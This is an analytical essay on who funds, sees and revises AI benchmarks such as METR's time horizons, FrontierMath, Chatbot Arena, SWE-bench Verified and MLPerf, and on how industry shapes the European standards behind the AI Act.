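METR's January revision reduced the measured lead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 over OpenAI's GPT-5. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old version and 1.5 times on the new one. There is no sign that METR intended this, and the estimates are so noisy that neither ratio means much. But a reviser who wanted to reduce Anthropic's lead could have tried several sets of new tasks and kept one that did.

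A change of software can have the same effect. METR found that GPT-4o and o3, both from OpenAI, did significantly better on the old tasks with its old software than with Inspect, while the three Anthropic models it tested did not. The difference for o3 disappeared on the new tasks, so it may not have mattered, but METR could only learn that by testing with both pieces of software.

METR also uses judgment when it chooses a scaffold for each model, decides whether the model had enough tokens (the units of text it processes), rules on suspected cheating, and estimates the human time for most of its longest tasks. If only one company's model can complete a task, raising the estimate from 8 hours to 16 will tend to raise that company's horizon. METR doesn't measure every model, and in mid-2026 its website listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without an estimate. AI companies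 provide METR with model access and tokens, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

METR's main safeguard is that it publishes its analysis code and much of its data, so Fithian and ErnestScribbler could redo the calculations without its permission. This makes biased choices easier to discover. METR could also help prevent them by announcing its rules for choosing tasks, scaffolds and overlapping models before it sees any results. The task group that set the value of Planck's constant similarly had a deadline for new measurements and a published statistical method.

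Who can start a revision matters too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that the models being tested can help revise. Models judge whether claims in AI-written research reports are true. If a model's judgment differs from the benchmark's answer, the model submits evidence, and an auditor decides whether to change the answer before scoring the model. Huang and colleagues had good reason to try this, since specialists working alone were right on only 60.8% of hidden test claims in their own fields, but reached 90.9% after four rounds of reviewing evidence the models submitted.

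This method misses errors that a model shares with the benchmark, because the model challenges only answers that differ from its own. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 answers are wrong, and a model gets 60 of those questions right and makes the same mistake as the benchmark on the other 40. If the auditor accepts all 60 objections, the model's score rises by 6 percentage points but still includes 4 points for wrong answers. Employ America made a similar complaint about the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which had intervened only when bad data pushed inflation up. Testing many companies' models would expose more of the remaining errors, but a company that entered more models would still get more corrections in its favor.

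AI companies can also prevent linking by withdrawing a model. METR tested an early version of GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1-preview on its new tasks shortly before the models became unavailable, and had to use the old software to do it. Nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are public, because anyone with a copy can keep running it. An evaluator that wants to compare results over many years should therefore run several such models on every version of its test.

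## Who pays for AI benchmarks and who sees the questions

AI companies are involved in most of the benchmarks that rank them. They may pay for the questions, see some in advance, or vote on the benchmark's next version.

| | Who pays | Who can see the questions | Who decides on revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–4 | OpenAI | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for most of them | Epoch AI |
| Chatbot Arena | At first grants and donations, later investors and AI companies | Visitors write them, and companies see those sent to their models | The company that runs the site |
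| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI paid for the clean-up | Everyone | Its academic makers, with OpenAI in 2024 |
| MLPerf | Members of MLCommons | Everyone | Members, by consensus or vote |
| AILuminate | Members of MLCommons | MLCommons and the people who write them | MLCommons, with a working group |

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 without telling the public that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch AI later acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see nearly all the problems and solutions, while Epoch AI couldn't show them to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's role, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December.

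OpenAI funded Epoch AI's math benchmark, then advertised that o3 had scored 25.2% on it, when the previous best was 2%. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for the benchmark, and most had assumed that only Epoch AI would use them, according to a LessWrong post described in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The contract with OpenAI did allow Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that the sponsor was an AI company, so OpenAI isn't to blame for all of the secrecy.

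In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems. The agreement was verbal and left OpenAI with other advantages, since a company that has the questions and answers can use them to choose between versions of a model without training on them.

Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. OpenAI's higher score doesn't prove that it cheated. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a better scaffold or more computing power, and notes that OpenAI's score came from 180 problems and Epoch AI's from 290. But outsiders couldn't check these explanations because they had neither the problems nor OpenAI's set-up.

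As the main safeguard, Epoch AI withheld from OpenAI the solutions to 50 of the original problems, and 20 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems along with their solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 in at least one of two runs, and that five of those eight were among the withheld problems. The model therefore solved 25% of the problems OpenAI couldn't see and 11% of those it could, the opposite of what training on the answers would produce.

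These numbers are too small to show whether access made a difference. If it made none, a result at least this favorable to the held-back problems would occur about 18% of the time. A moderate amount of cheating could also go undetected. If a model scored around 50% overall, its scores on the two groups would have to differ by almost 30 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

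Secrecy also hid mistakes. 量子位 reports that OpenAI found more errors than it expected during its own testing, and Epoch AI then started an audit. It used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, and mathematicians checked the results. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It eventually corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven. FrontierMath had been in use for a year and a half by then, and rival labs had never been able to compare their models' answers with the answer key.

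OpenAI could make that comparison for most problems, so it could have reported only the errors that lowered its own models' scores. There is no sign that it did. Epoch AI reviewed every problem with a competitor's model as well as OpenAI's, which was a good way to reduce the risk.

The revision left 41 private problems in Tier 4. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

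Epoch AI has negotiated better terms since 2024. When xAI paid it to test Grok 4 in July 2025, Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and published a Tier 4 score of only 2%. It then built a successor benchmark from unsolved mathematical problems, with a grant from Schmidt Sciences for the pilot, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. A program called a verifier checks each proposed solution.

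According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI is the sole owner of the benchmark, and anyone can buy access to the verifiers. As of July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer. It is an improvement that rivals can now buy the same access, but Epoch AI still earns money from a company it tests.

### Chatbot Arena

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site converts the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

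The test has no answer key to leak, and visitors keep it current by writing new requests. But a company receives every request the site sends to its model, so popular companies collect many examples of what visitors ask.

In April 2025, Meta took second place on the LMArena leaderboard with an unreleased version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. The released version later ranked 32nd. LMArena's operators said Meta had not followed the leaderboard's policy as they understood it, and they updated the rules.

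Later that month Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which examined about two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. Many of them worked at Cohere, a company whose own models the site ranks. They found three ways in which the site favored large companies:

- Some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.
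- Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data. A group of 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, received 29.7% between them.
- The site had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to visitors, or nearly so, but officially listed only 47 as retired.

Private testing can raise a rating by luck alone. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions and random error typically moves each rating by 10 points. The highest of the ten ratings will be about 15 points too high on average. New votes after the release will gradually remove this advantage, but not the advantage of choosing a version that visitors really prefer, perhaps because it is friendlier or uses more formatting.

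Singh and colleagues trained a small model on different mixtures of text to test how much Arena data would help. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test made from Arena requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on a general knowledge test didn't improve. This is good evidence that the data help a model please Arena visitors, but a large company with plenty of its own user data would probably gain less.

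The operators replied that the study contained factual errors and understated the share of open models. They had published their policy on private testing in March 2024, and said any company could submit as many models as it wanted. They also argued that choosing the best of several different models isn't a statistical bias, because people really do prefer the chosen model. They agreed to improve how the site selects models for votes, but refused to publish scores for unreleased models.

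Some of these objections are fair. Singh and colleagues identified private models partly by asking them who had made them, which can give wrong answers. But the reply about equal opportunity is weak, because few small companies can afford to build 27 versions, and visitors who saw one published rating could not tell how many others the company had discarded. Limiting each company to a few private tests, or publishing how many it ran, would have dealt with most of the problem.

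The site's independence matters more now that it sets the rules for ranking its own customers, as credit rating agencies do. Its founders turned it into a company in 2025, and investors led by Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment fund put in $100 million. It began selling evaluations to AI companies that September. In January 2026 it shortened its name to Arena and raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion.

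### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench is a programming test that academics at Princeton published in 2023. It has 2,294 tasks taken from real bug reports on 12 open-source projects. The model edits the project's code, and automatic tests check whether the bug is gone.

Many of the tasks in the programming benchmark SWE-bench were unfair. In 2024 OpenAI paid 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of them, and worked with the benchmark's makers to release 500 that passed, under the name SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon used this version as their main programming benchmark, although OpenAI, one of those companies, had helped choose the tasks.

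In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised others to do the same. It gave two reasons:

- Its engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve reliably. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests, which rejected correct solutions because they demanded a particular way of writing the code or checked for features the task never mentioned.
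- GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions from memory, which showed contamination.

OpenAI had picked tasks that its model struggled with, so the first figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500. That is still a serious problem for ranking the best models, which were less than a percentage point apart.

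Outside research supports the second reason. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang and colleagues asked models to name the file containing a bug from the bug report alone. The best model was right 76% of the time on SWE-bench tasks, but at most 53% of the time on projects outside the benchmark. Familiarity with well-known projects could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

OpenAI also stood to gain from retiring SWE-bench Verified, because Anthropic was slightly ahead on it and OpenAI had just claimed the best result on SWE-bench Pro, the test it recommended instead. Scale AI, which is 49% owned by Meta, makes SWE-bench Pro, so the replacement wasn't clearly more independent. But OpenAI published its evidence, including contamination in its own model, and the case for retiring the benchmark was strong regardless of OpenAI's interest.

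Other companies only partly agreed. Anthropic began to emphasize SWE-bench Pro but kept reporting scores on the old test, including 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If all 82 tests rejected every correct solution, a model that had not seen the answers could have scored no more than about 84%. Either the faulty tests were easier to pass than OpenAI thought, or Mythos had seen some of the answers. Anthropic said Mythos still outscored the previous model when the company excluded tasks that showed signs of memorization.

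There was no rule about who could retire SWE-bench Verified or what evidence they would need. OpenAI could influence the decision because it is a leading company whose choices others notice. A small company with the same evidence would have had much less influence.

### MLPerf and AILuminate

MLCommons, a nonprofit with technology companies and universities as members, has written procedures for such decisions. Its oldest benchmark, MLPerf, measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Companies like Nvidia, Google and AMD use the results to sell chips, and they also help write the rules.

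A typical round works as follows:

1. A working group of members chooses the models to run and sets the rules. It looks for consensus and votes if it can't find one, with one vote for each organization.
2. Every company submits its results and code by the same deadline, before it can see its competitors' results.
3. The companies spend several weeks inspecting one another's submissions and filing objections. A committee of submitters decides on the objections, and a company may have to correct or withdraw a result.
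4. In the rounds that measure how fast systems run models, an auditor also checks a few submissions.
5. MLCommons publishes all the results on the same day.

The main category requires every company to run the same model to the same accuracy, so a company can't win by using an easier model. Another category allows more freedom, and MLCommons reports its results separately.

The companies that MLPerf measures also revise it. This arrangement resembles LIBOR, but the incentives differ. Banks could often help one another's traders by submitting a false rate, whereas a false MLPerf result for Nvidia would hurt AMD, which has the expertise and the motive to find it.

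Rivalry among members protects them better than it protects people outside the group. Large members can afford to attend every meeting and run the most expensive tests, while chip buyers and small start-ups often can't. Companies can also test in private and then not submit, or withdraw a result before publication. AMD submitted no results for its main AI chips until 2024. The public doesn't see the results that companies leave out, so MLPerf has a milder version of Chatbot Arena's problem.

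MLPerf can publish its tasks because it measures speed. A company that knows which model it has to run still has to run it quickly, and the rules forbid software that detects the benchmark and takes shortcuts. Revisions break continuity with earlier results. In June 2025, for example, MLPerf replaced a training task based on GPT-3 with one based on the much newer Llama 3.1, and times on the two can't be compared directly.

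AILuminate, which MLCommons launched in December 2024, tests how often chatbots give harmful answers. MLCommons can't publish the prompts, because a developer could train a model to refuse exactly those requests. MLCommons describes a set of 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of harm, with more in reserve. It is building a system to replace prompts when data show that they no longer distinguish between models, and to check that each replacement keeps the categories balanced.

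The benchmark's grades compare a model with a reference system made from freely available models. Suppose the reference gives unsafe answers to 4% of the prompts and a new model to 1.6%. If harder replacement prompts double these rates to 8% and 3.2%, the new model still gives unsafe answers 0.4 times as often as the reference, so its grade stays the same. This simple form of linking works as long as the new prompts raise both rates by about the same factor.

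Rivalry is a weaker safeguard here than in MLPerf, where chip companies compete for first place and what helps one hurts the others. AI developers could all benefit from an easy safety test that gives each of them a good grade to advertise, so the outside members of the working group matter more.

MLCommons also wants to let volunteers from member organizations write prompts, alongside its staff, hired specialists and members of the public. This would add variety, but employees of companies whose models are being tested could then see some of the questions. MLCommons plans to record who wrote each prompt and why, so it could leave out a company's prompts when testing that company's model.

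The reserve prompts helped AILuminate earn 75 out of 100 for longevity from BenchRisk, a framework that checks benchmarks against 57 ways they can fail. The median for 26 benchmarks was 5. The score reflects the precautions AILuminate has taken, and how well they work will become clear only after years of use.

### Secret questions and open procedures

Secrecy protects a test from contamination but makes it harder for outsiders to find errors or favoritism. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a benchmark's questions, answers and scoring rules private, while publishing what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They propose this as a way to get most of the benefits of both secrecy and openness.

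The College Board already does roughly this with the SAT, the American university entrance exam, keeping upcoming questions secret but publishing detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Truong and colleagues also review economic models in which hiding part of a test discourages people from gaming it, because they have to prepare for everything. In some models, openness works better, especially when preparing for the test makes people better at the real task.

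Questions are harder to keep secret when testing AI models than when testing students, because an evaluator usually has to send each question to the developer's servers, where the developer could store it. To avoid this, Epoch AI ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers, which was possible only because DeepSeek had released the model's weights. So many requests failed that Epoch AI had to settle for a sample of 100 problems.

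The US National Institute of Standards and Technology avoids the problem in its face recognition tests. Companies give it their software, and the test images never leave its computers. Frontier labs would be much more reluctant to hand over their best models, which are worth far more and could be stolen. AILuminate relies on agreements with developers, who must allow MLCommons to send thousands of prompts that their systems would normally block as abuse, and a developer that expected a bad grade could refuse.

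Some tests don't need secret questions. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch AI published the problems and the testing code, and a computer checks every proof. Nobody could train on the answers at the start because nobody knew them. Once people solve some of the problems, Epoch AI can drop those whose solutions a model might have seen and compare all models on the rest.

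GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in the official run, for a score of 3%. Epoch AI then made many extra attempts, often with larger budgets, and Astra solved three more. Epoch AI published these attempts separately and left the score at 3%. Chatbot Arena could have handled private testing the same way, by publishing the extra results without letting companies choose among them.

However, the method works only with unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can check. Few subjects outside mathematics and programming have many of these, so the method can't test, for example, whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice.

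### The "Benchmark Ceiling" model

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, turn the case for secret questions and open procedures into a mathematical model. They treat a benchmark's validity, meaning how well it distinguishes between the best models, as something that wears out and needs renewal. In their model, validity changes from one period to the next like this:

next validity = (1 − δ) × current validity + A

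Here δ is the rate of decay and A is renewal. Decay speeds up as AI models improve and as more people see the questions. Renewal increases with spending, access to experts who can write hard questions, and the accountability of whoever runs the benchmark. Open procedures and independence from AI companies increase accountability.

If δ and A stay constant, validity settles at A/δ. These invented numbers show why the combination matters:

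| | Decay per period | Renewal per period | Validity settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public questions, open procedures | 50% | 20 | 40 |
| Secret questions, secret procedures | 20% | 8 | 40 |
| Secret questions, open procedures | 20% | 20 | 100 |

In practice, decay won't stay constant, because models keep improving. If it rose from 20% to 25% in the last row, renewal would have to rise from 20 to 25 to keep validity at 100. Each new question also costs more, because fewer experts can write one that the best models get wrong. Esposito and Zhang add that a benchmark maker receives only part of the value of a good benchmark, so it spends too little on renewal. This fits the case of FrontierMath, where Epoch AI approached several possible funders before making its deal with OpenAI.

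The model also includes capture, in which a company spends money to increase the weight of questions that suit its systems. The company gains more from this when more depends on the score and when the people who design the benchmark are easier to influence. Esposito and Zhang think companies are more likely to influence which questions a benchmark includes than how those questions are weighted.

Esposito and Zhang assume that exposure speeds up decay, that open procedures improve accountability and that accountability improves renewal. Their main conclusion, that secret questions with open procedures work best, follows almost directly from these assumptions. The model is a clear way to state the argument, but it isn't independent evidence for it.

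The model also leaves out some of what went wrong with FrontierMath. In the model, secrecy has no effect on accountability, but keeping FrontierMath's questions secret allowed many errors to remain for a year and a half. Publishing questions could sometimes increase validity if it helps people find mistakes. The model also uses one level of exposure for everybody, while OpenAI could see most of FrontierMath's problems and its competitors couldn't.

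Open procedures may also reveal more than the model allows. A detailed description of how a benchmark's questions are written helps a developer produce thousands of similar ones for training. MLCommons would face this problem if it published precise specifications for new AILuminate prompts.

The only data in Esposito and Zhang's paper are about pay. They cover more than 1,000 professionals and come from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. The premium people earned over their usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This supports the claim that good question writers are scarce and expensive, a conclusion that also suits micro1's business. The data don't measure how fast benchmarks decay or whether open procedures slow that decay.

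Esposito and Zhang list several of these gaps themselves and propose a shared "benchmark observatory" to collect the missing data. The study by Akhtar and colleagues included too few private benchmarks to show whether secrecy helps. A better test would be to publish a random half of a new benchmark's questions, keep the other half secret, and track the scores of many companies' models on both halves for a few years.

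## The European standards behind the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for AI systems and leaves most of the technical detail to private standards bodies. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. The maker of such a system must reduce its risks to an "acceptable" level, but the Act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it.

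Companies can find the details of how to comply with the AI Act in harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the European Commission has requested and approved. A system that meets one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must assume it meets the parts of the law that the standard covers. A company can use another method, but must then show that it satisfies the law. Most companies will probably follow the standards, so the people who write and revise them have a lot of influence over what the law requires in practice.

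### From a request to a legal presumption

The EU has worked this way since 1985, mostly for the safety of products such as toys and medical devices. The AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to protect fundamental rights as well, according to researchers cited in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. A standard goes through five steps:

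1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of Europe's three recognized standards bodies. For AI it chose CEN and CENELEC, private organizations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR.
2. Working groups of their joint committee on AI, known as JTC 21, write a draft.
3. The draft goes out for public enquiry. Anyone from a member country can comment, even without belonging to a national standards body, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation.
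4. The national bodies vote on the final text.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and its own request. If it approves, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins.

The last step gives a private text legal force, much as the SEC's recognition does for American accounting standards. The European Commission can refuse to cite a standard but can't rewrite it. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials were registered with JTC 21. They can attend as observers and explain the law but don't draft or vote.

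The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public interest requires access to them. National standards bodies still sell them. Germany's DIN charges at least €149.80 for the German edition of the first AI Act standard (DIN, 2026).

### Who votes and who pays

Experts join JTC 21 through a national standards body, which usually charges a membership fee, and they typically cover their own travel costs. In the working groups they speak for themselves and their employers. National delegations vote, following positions agreed in their national committees.

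Four organizations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers can take part in the discussions but can't vote. The EU gives them a total of about €4.2 million a year for all their work on standards, of which AI is only a part. The consumer group gets €1.37 million of this and the trade unions get €366,000.

A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. This weakens the usual reply to worries about industry influence, which is that the votes belong to countries. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A delegation head has to present the position agreed at home, but can influence that position.

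Industry also has a majority on the national committees whose membership is public. It held 30 of 52 places in the Netherlands and more than half in France, where civil society had 4%. Membership lists may understate the imbalance, because someone who worked on one national committee estimated that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

The small-business organization leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the trade unions lead a task group on making the committee more inclusive. These posts let them influence the agenda, but they still cannot vote on the result.

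### Counting the committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee or whom others described as taking part, and added a few from conference pages and similar sources. It published the result in January 2025:

| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
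| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Of the 143 people, 55% came from companies or consultancies. Most of the company employees worked for European firms, but a few large foreign firms sent several people each. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each sent four.

The count is incomplete and relies on what people choose to put online. The Commission said at the time that more than 200 experts were involved. If there were exactly 200, the count missed 57 of them, and the true share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere between 39% and 68%. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias, but consultants have more reason than civil servants to advertise this work on LinkedIn.

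The committee's inclusiveness group launched a survey in March 2025 that seems to contradict the count. According to the Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts in the survey. Both results could be right if many consultants called themselves independent, because companies alone made up 38% of the first count. Outsiders can't check this because the survey results are on a platform that requires a login.

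The Commission also argues that companies have the necessary expertise and will be the main users of the standards. It declined to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups because those rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a good argument against banning company experts, but it doesn't justify keeping secret who employs them. Accounting boards draw on companies' knowledge by inviting public comments, while their voting members have to cut ties with former employers.

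Even the Commission can't see on the committee's platform who employs each expert, only which national body appointed them, so it can't easily tell whether seven similar comments come from seven countries or one company. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. Her decision of November 25, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), found no maladministration. It encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open, though the Ombudsman can't force it to do so.

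### The fight over ISO/IEC 42001

A majority on a committee doesn't prove capture. Carpenter and Moss would also ask whether companies had moved a standard away from its public purpose. The best evidence on that question comes from a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, a global standard for how organizations manage AI.

According to an anonymous expert who sat on both the global and the European committee, large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt 42001 as its quality management standard. This would have saved companies that already followed 42001 a lot of trouble. A Microsoft employee who had edited the global text was also the editor for the European work.

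ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risks to the organization, while the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. Under its definition of risk, a company could have weighed harm to people against lost profit. The Commission assessed the standard and ruled it unsuitable. JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line, keep what fitted the Act and depart from the rest. This produced a separate European standard, EN 18286.

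This is the clearest case in which a safeguard worked. Companies campaigned for a particular text, and a public authority used its power to refuse it. The Commission could also judge the drafts itself. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of them and found problems with their scope, level of detail and fit with each other. For earlier laws the Commission had hired the consultancy EY to assess standards, which would have been awkward here because EY also had people on JTC 21.

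But the dispute held up work on quality management for more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that large companies welcomed the delay. The global standards also kept much of their influence. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled global ones, and company employees had edited six of the seven global texts with a named editor.

EN 18286 also covers how a company organizes its work and doesn't set a score that an AI system must reach. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties warned that a company could follow every step for detecting bias and still sell a biased system. Rules about process are easier to agree on than a benchmark and stay useful longer, but they don't settle the hardest question, which is how well the AI system itself must perform.

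### Missed deadlines and the 2026 amendment

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. After CEN and CENELEC missed it, the Commission amended the request in June 2025 to extend the deadline to August, which they also missed. In October, CEN and CENELEC asked a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 to finish the six most delayed drafts, and aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

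A small group works faster, but it gives more influence to those who already had the time and money to be active. Using one is a milder shortcut than the IASB took in 2008, when it changed an accounting standard without consultation.

CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286 in June 2026, and the Commission's citation of it took effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard for the Act a week later.

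By then the EU had changed the law to allow for the delay. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives the late standards as one reason complying had become harder than expected.

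Postponing the rules was fair to companies that wanted to comply but had no standards to follow. But it also lets a committee with many industry members delay the industry's own rules by working slowly. There is no evidence that companies planned this, and some of them lose from the delay. For example, manufacturers of certain products can avoid an outside inspection only if they have applied standards covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and most of those standards don't exist yet.

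The amendment text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also directs the Commission to ask the standards bodies "without undue delay" for further standards that would let a company meet the AI Act and older product laws together. Under the preamble, these should build on the AI standards that JTC 21 is still writing.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

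General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, come under separate rules. The Commission hadn't requested any harmonised standards for them by October 2026. Instead, developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code gives them no presumption of conformity.

Independent chairs, many of them academics, led the drafting of the code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Almost 1,000 organizations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, but the model developers also had workshops with the chairs that other groups couldn't attend. This gave the companies better access, although the chairs kept control of the text. Most leading Western developers signed the code, but Meta refused.

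Before the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office and a board of national governments jointly assessed whether the code covered the law's requirements. Now the Commission decides and only has to take "utmost account" of the board's opinion. The amendment also removes the Commission's power to make a code valid throughout the EU. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman had opened an inquiry in February 2026 into how the Commission was deciding whether to use that power.

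Guidance can also change what the code requires in practice, without a new edition. One of the code's commitments requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives a legal interpretation of that commitment, with priorities and a checklist for companies. Such guidance is useful, but nobody votes on it, and the Commission also enforces the law. Companies or campaign groups that want to weaken or strengthen the code might find it easier to influence the guidance than to reopen the text.

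### Changing the computing threshold

The toughest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations. A common rule of thumb for the amount is:

training computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations and is over the threshold. If better methods let a developer reach the same ability with a quarter of the computation, the new model takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and falls below it. The threshold can also become too low, as cheaper computers let more developers cross it with models far behind the best.

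The Commission can change the threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators to it, through a delegated act, a type of law that it adopts on its own. Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block the act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using a list of criteria that includes benchmark results and the number of users. It can amend that list through delegated acts as well.

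A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models it thinks are dangerous. The Commission chooses and pays the panel's members, who must be independent of AI providers. National governments that use the experts may have to pay them at the same rate. The panel's money therefore doesn't come from the companies it may warn about, but the Commission could still choose experts who share its views. By November 2026 the panel had a chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and a vice-chair, Nicolas Moës.

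This arrangement is better protected from industry influence than JTC 21, because companies have no vote and elected politicians can block a change. But it is more exposed to political pressure. The Commission also wants to promote European AI companies, and a higher threshold would spare some of them expensive obligations.

Adding benchmarks would create more problems. The Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025) recommends updating results as models improve, but delegated acts are slow to adopt. Leading models took 14 months to saturate the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and drafting a new act and waiting for objections could take a large part of that time. Changing the benchmarks could also suddenly raise or lower the number of models classed as systemic-risk. The Act doesn't require the Commission to report which models would count under both the old and new tests, a simple way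 to link the two.

The threshold also depends on honest reporting, since developers calculate their own training computation. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) urged the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' computation figures and evaluation results.

### Powers that remain untested

The Commission doesn't appear to have changed the threshold, and the panel doesn't appear to have issued an alert. The harmonised standards haven't been revised either, because the only one in force is a first edition. CEN and CENELEC normally review their standards at least every five years. A revised text goes through the same drafting, enquiry, vote and citation as a new one.

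A company's system either meets a standard or doesn't, so continuity depends mainly on how long companies can still use the old edition to show compliance. In other industries, the Commission usually allows a transition period. A long transition protects companies that have already paid to comply, but it also keeps a weaker standard in use.

If a cited standard turns out to be inadequate, a national government or the European Parliament can file a formal objection. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. This route is useful to governments outvoted in CEN and CENELEC, but the Commission would be reviewing a standard it had already approved. A consumer group or small company would have to persuade a government or Parliament to object on its behalf.

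The Commission can also write its own rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies fail to deliver. In 2025, academics at the University of Birmingham urged it to do this through a more open process (*European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*). The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to write common specifications, even though CEN and CENELEC had already missed two deadlines. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. Because the Commission is so reluctant to use this power, the standards bodies have little reason to fear it and work faster.

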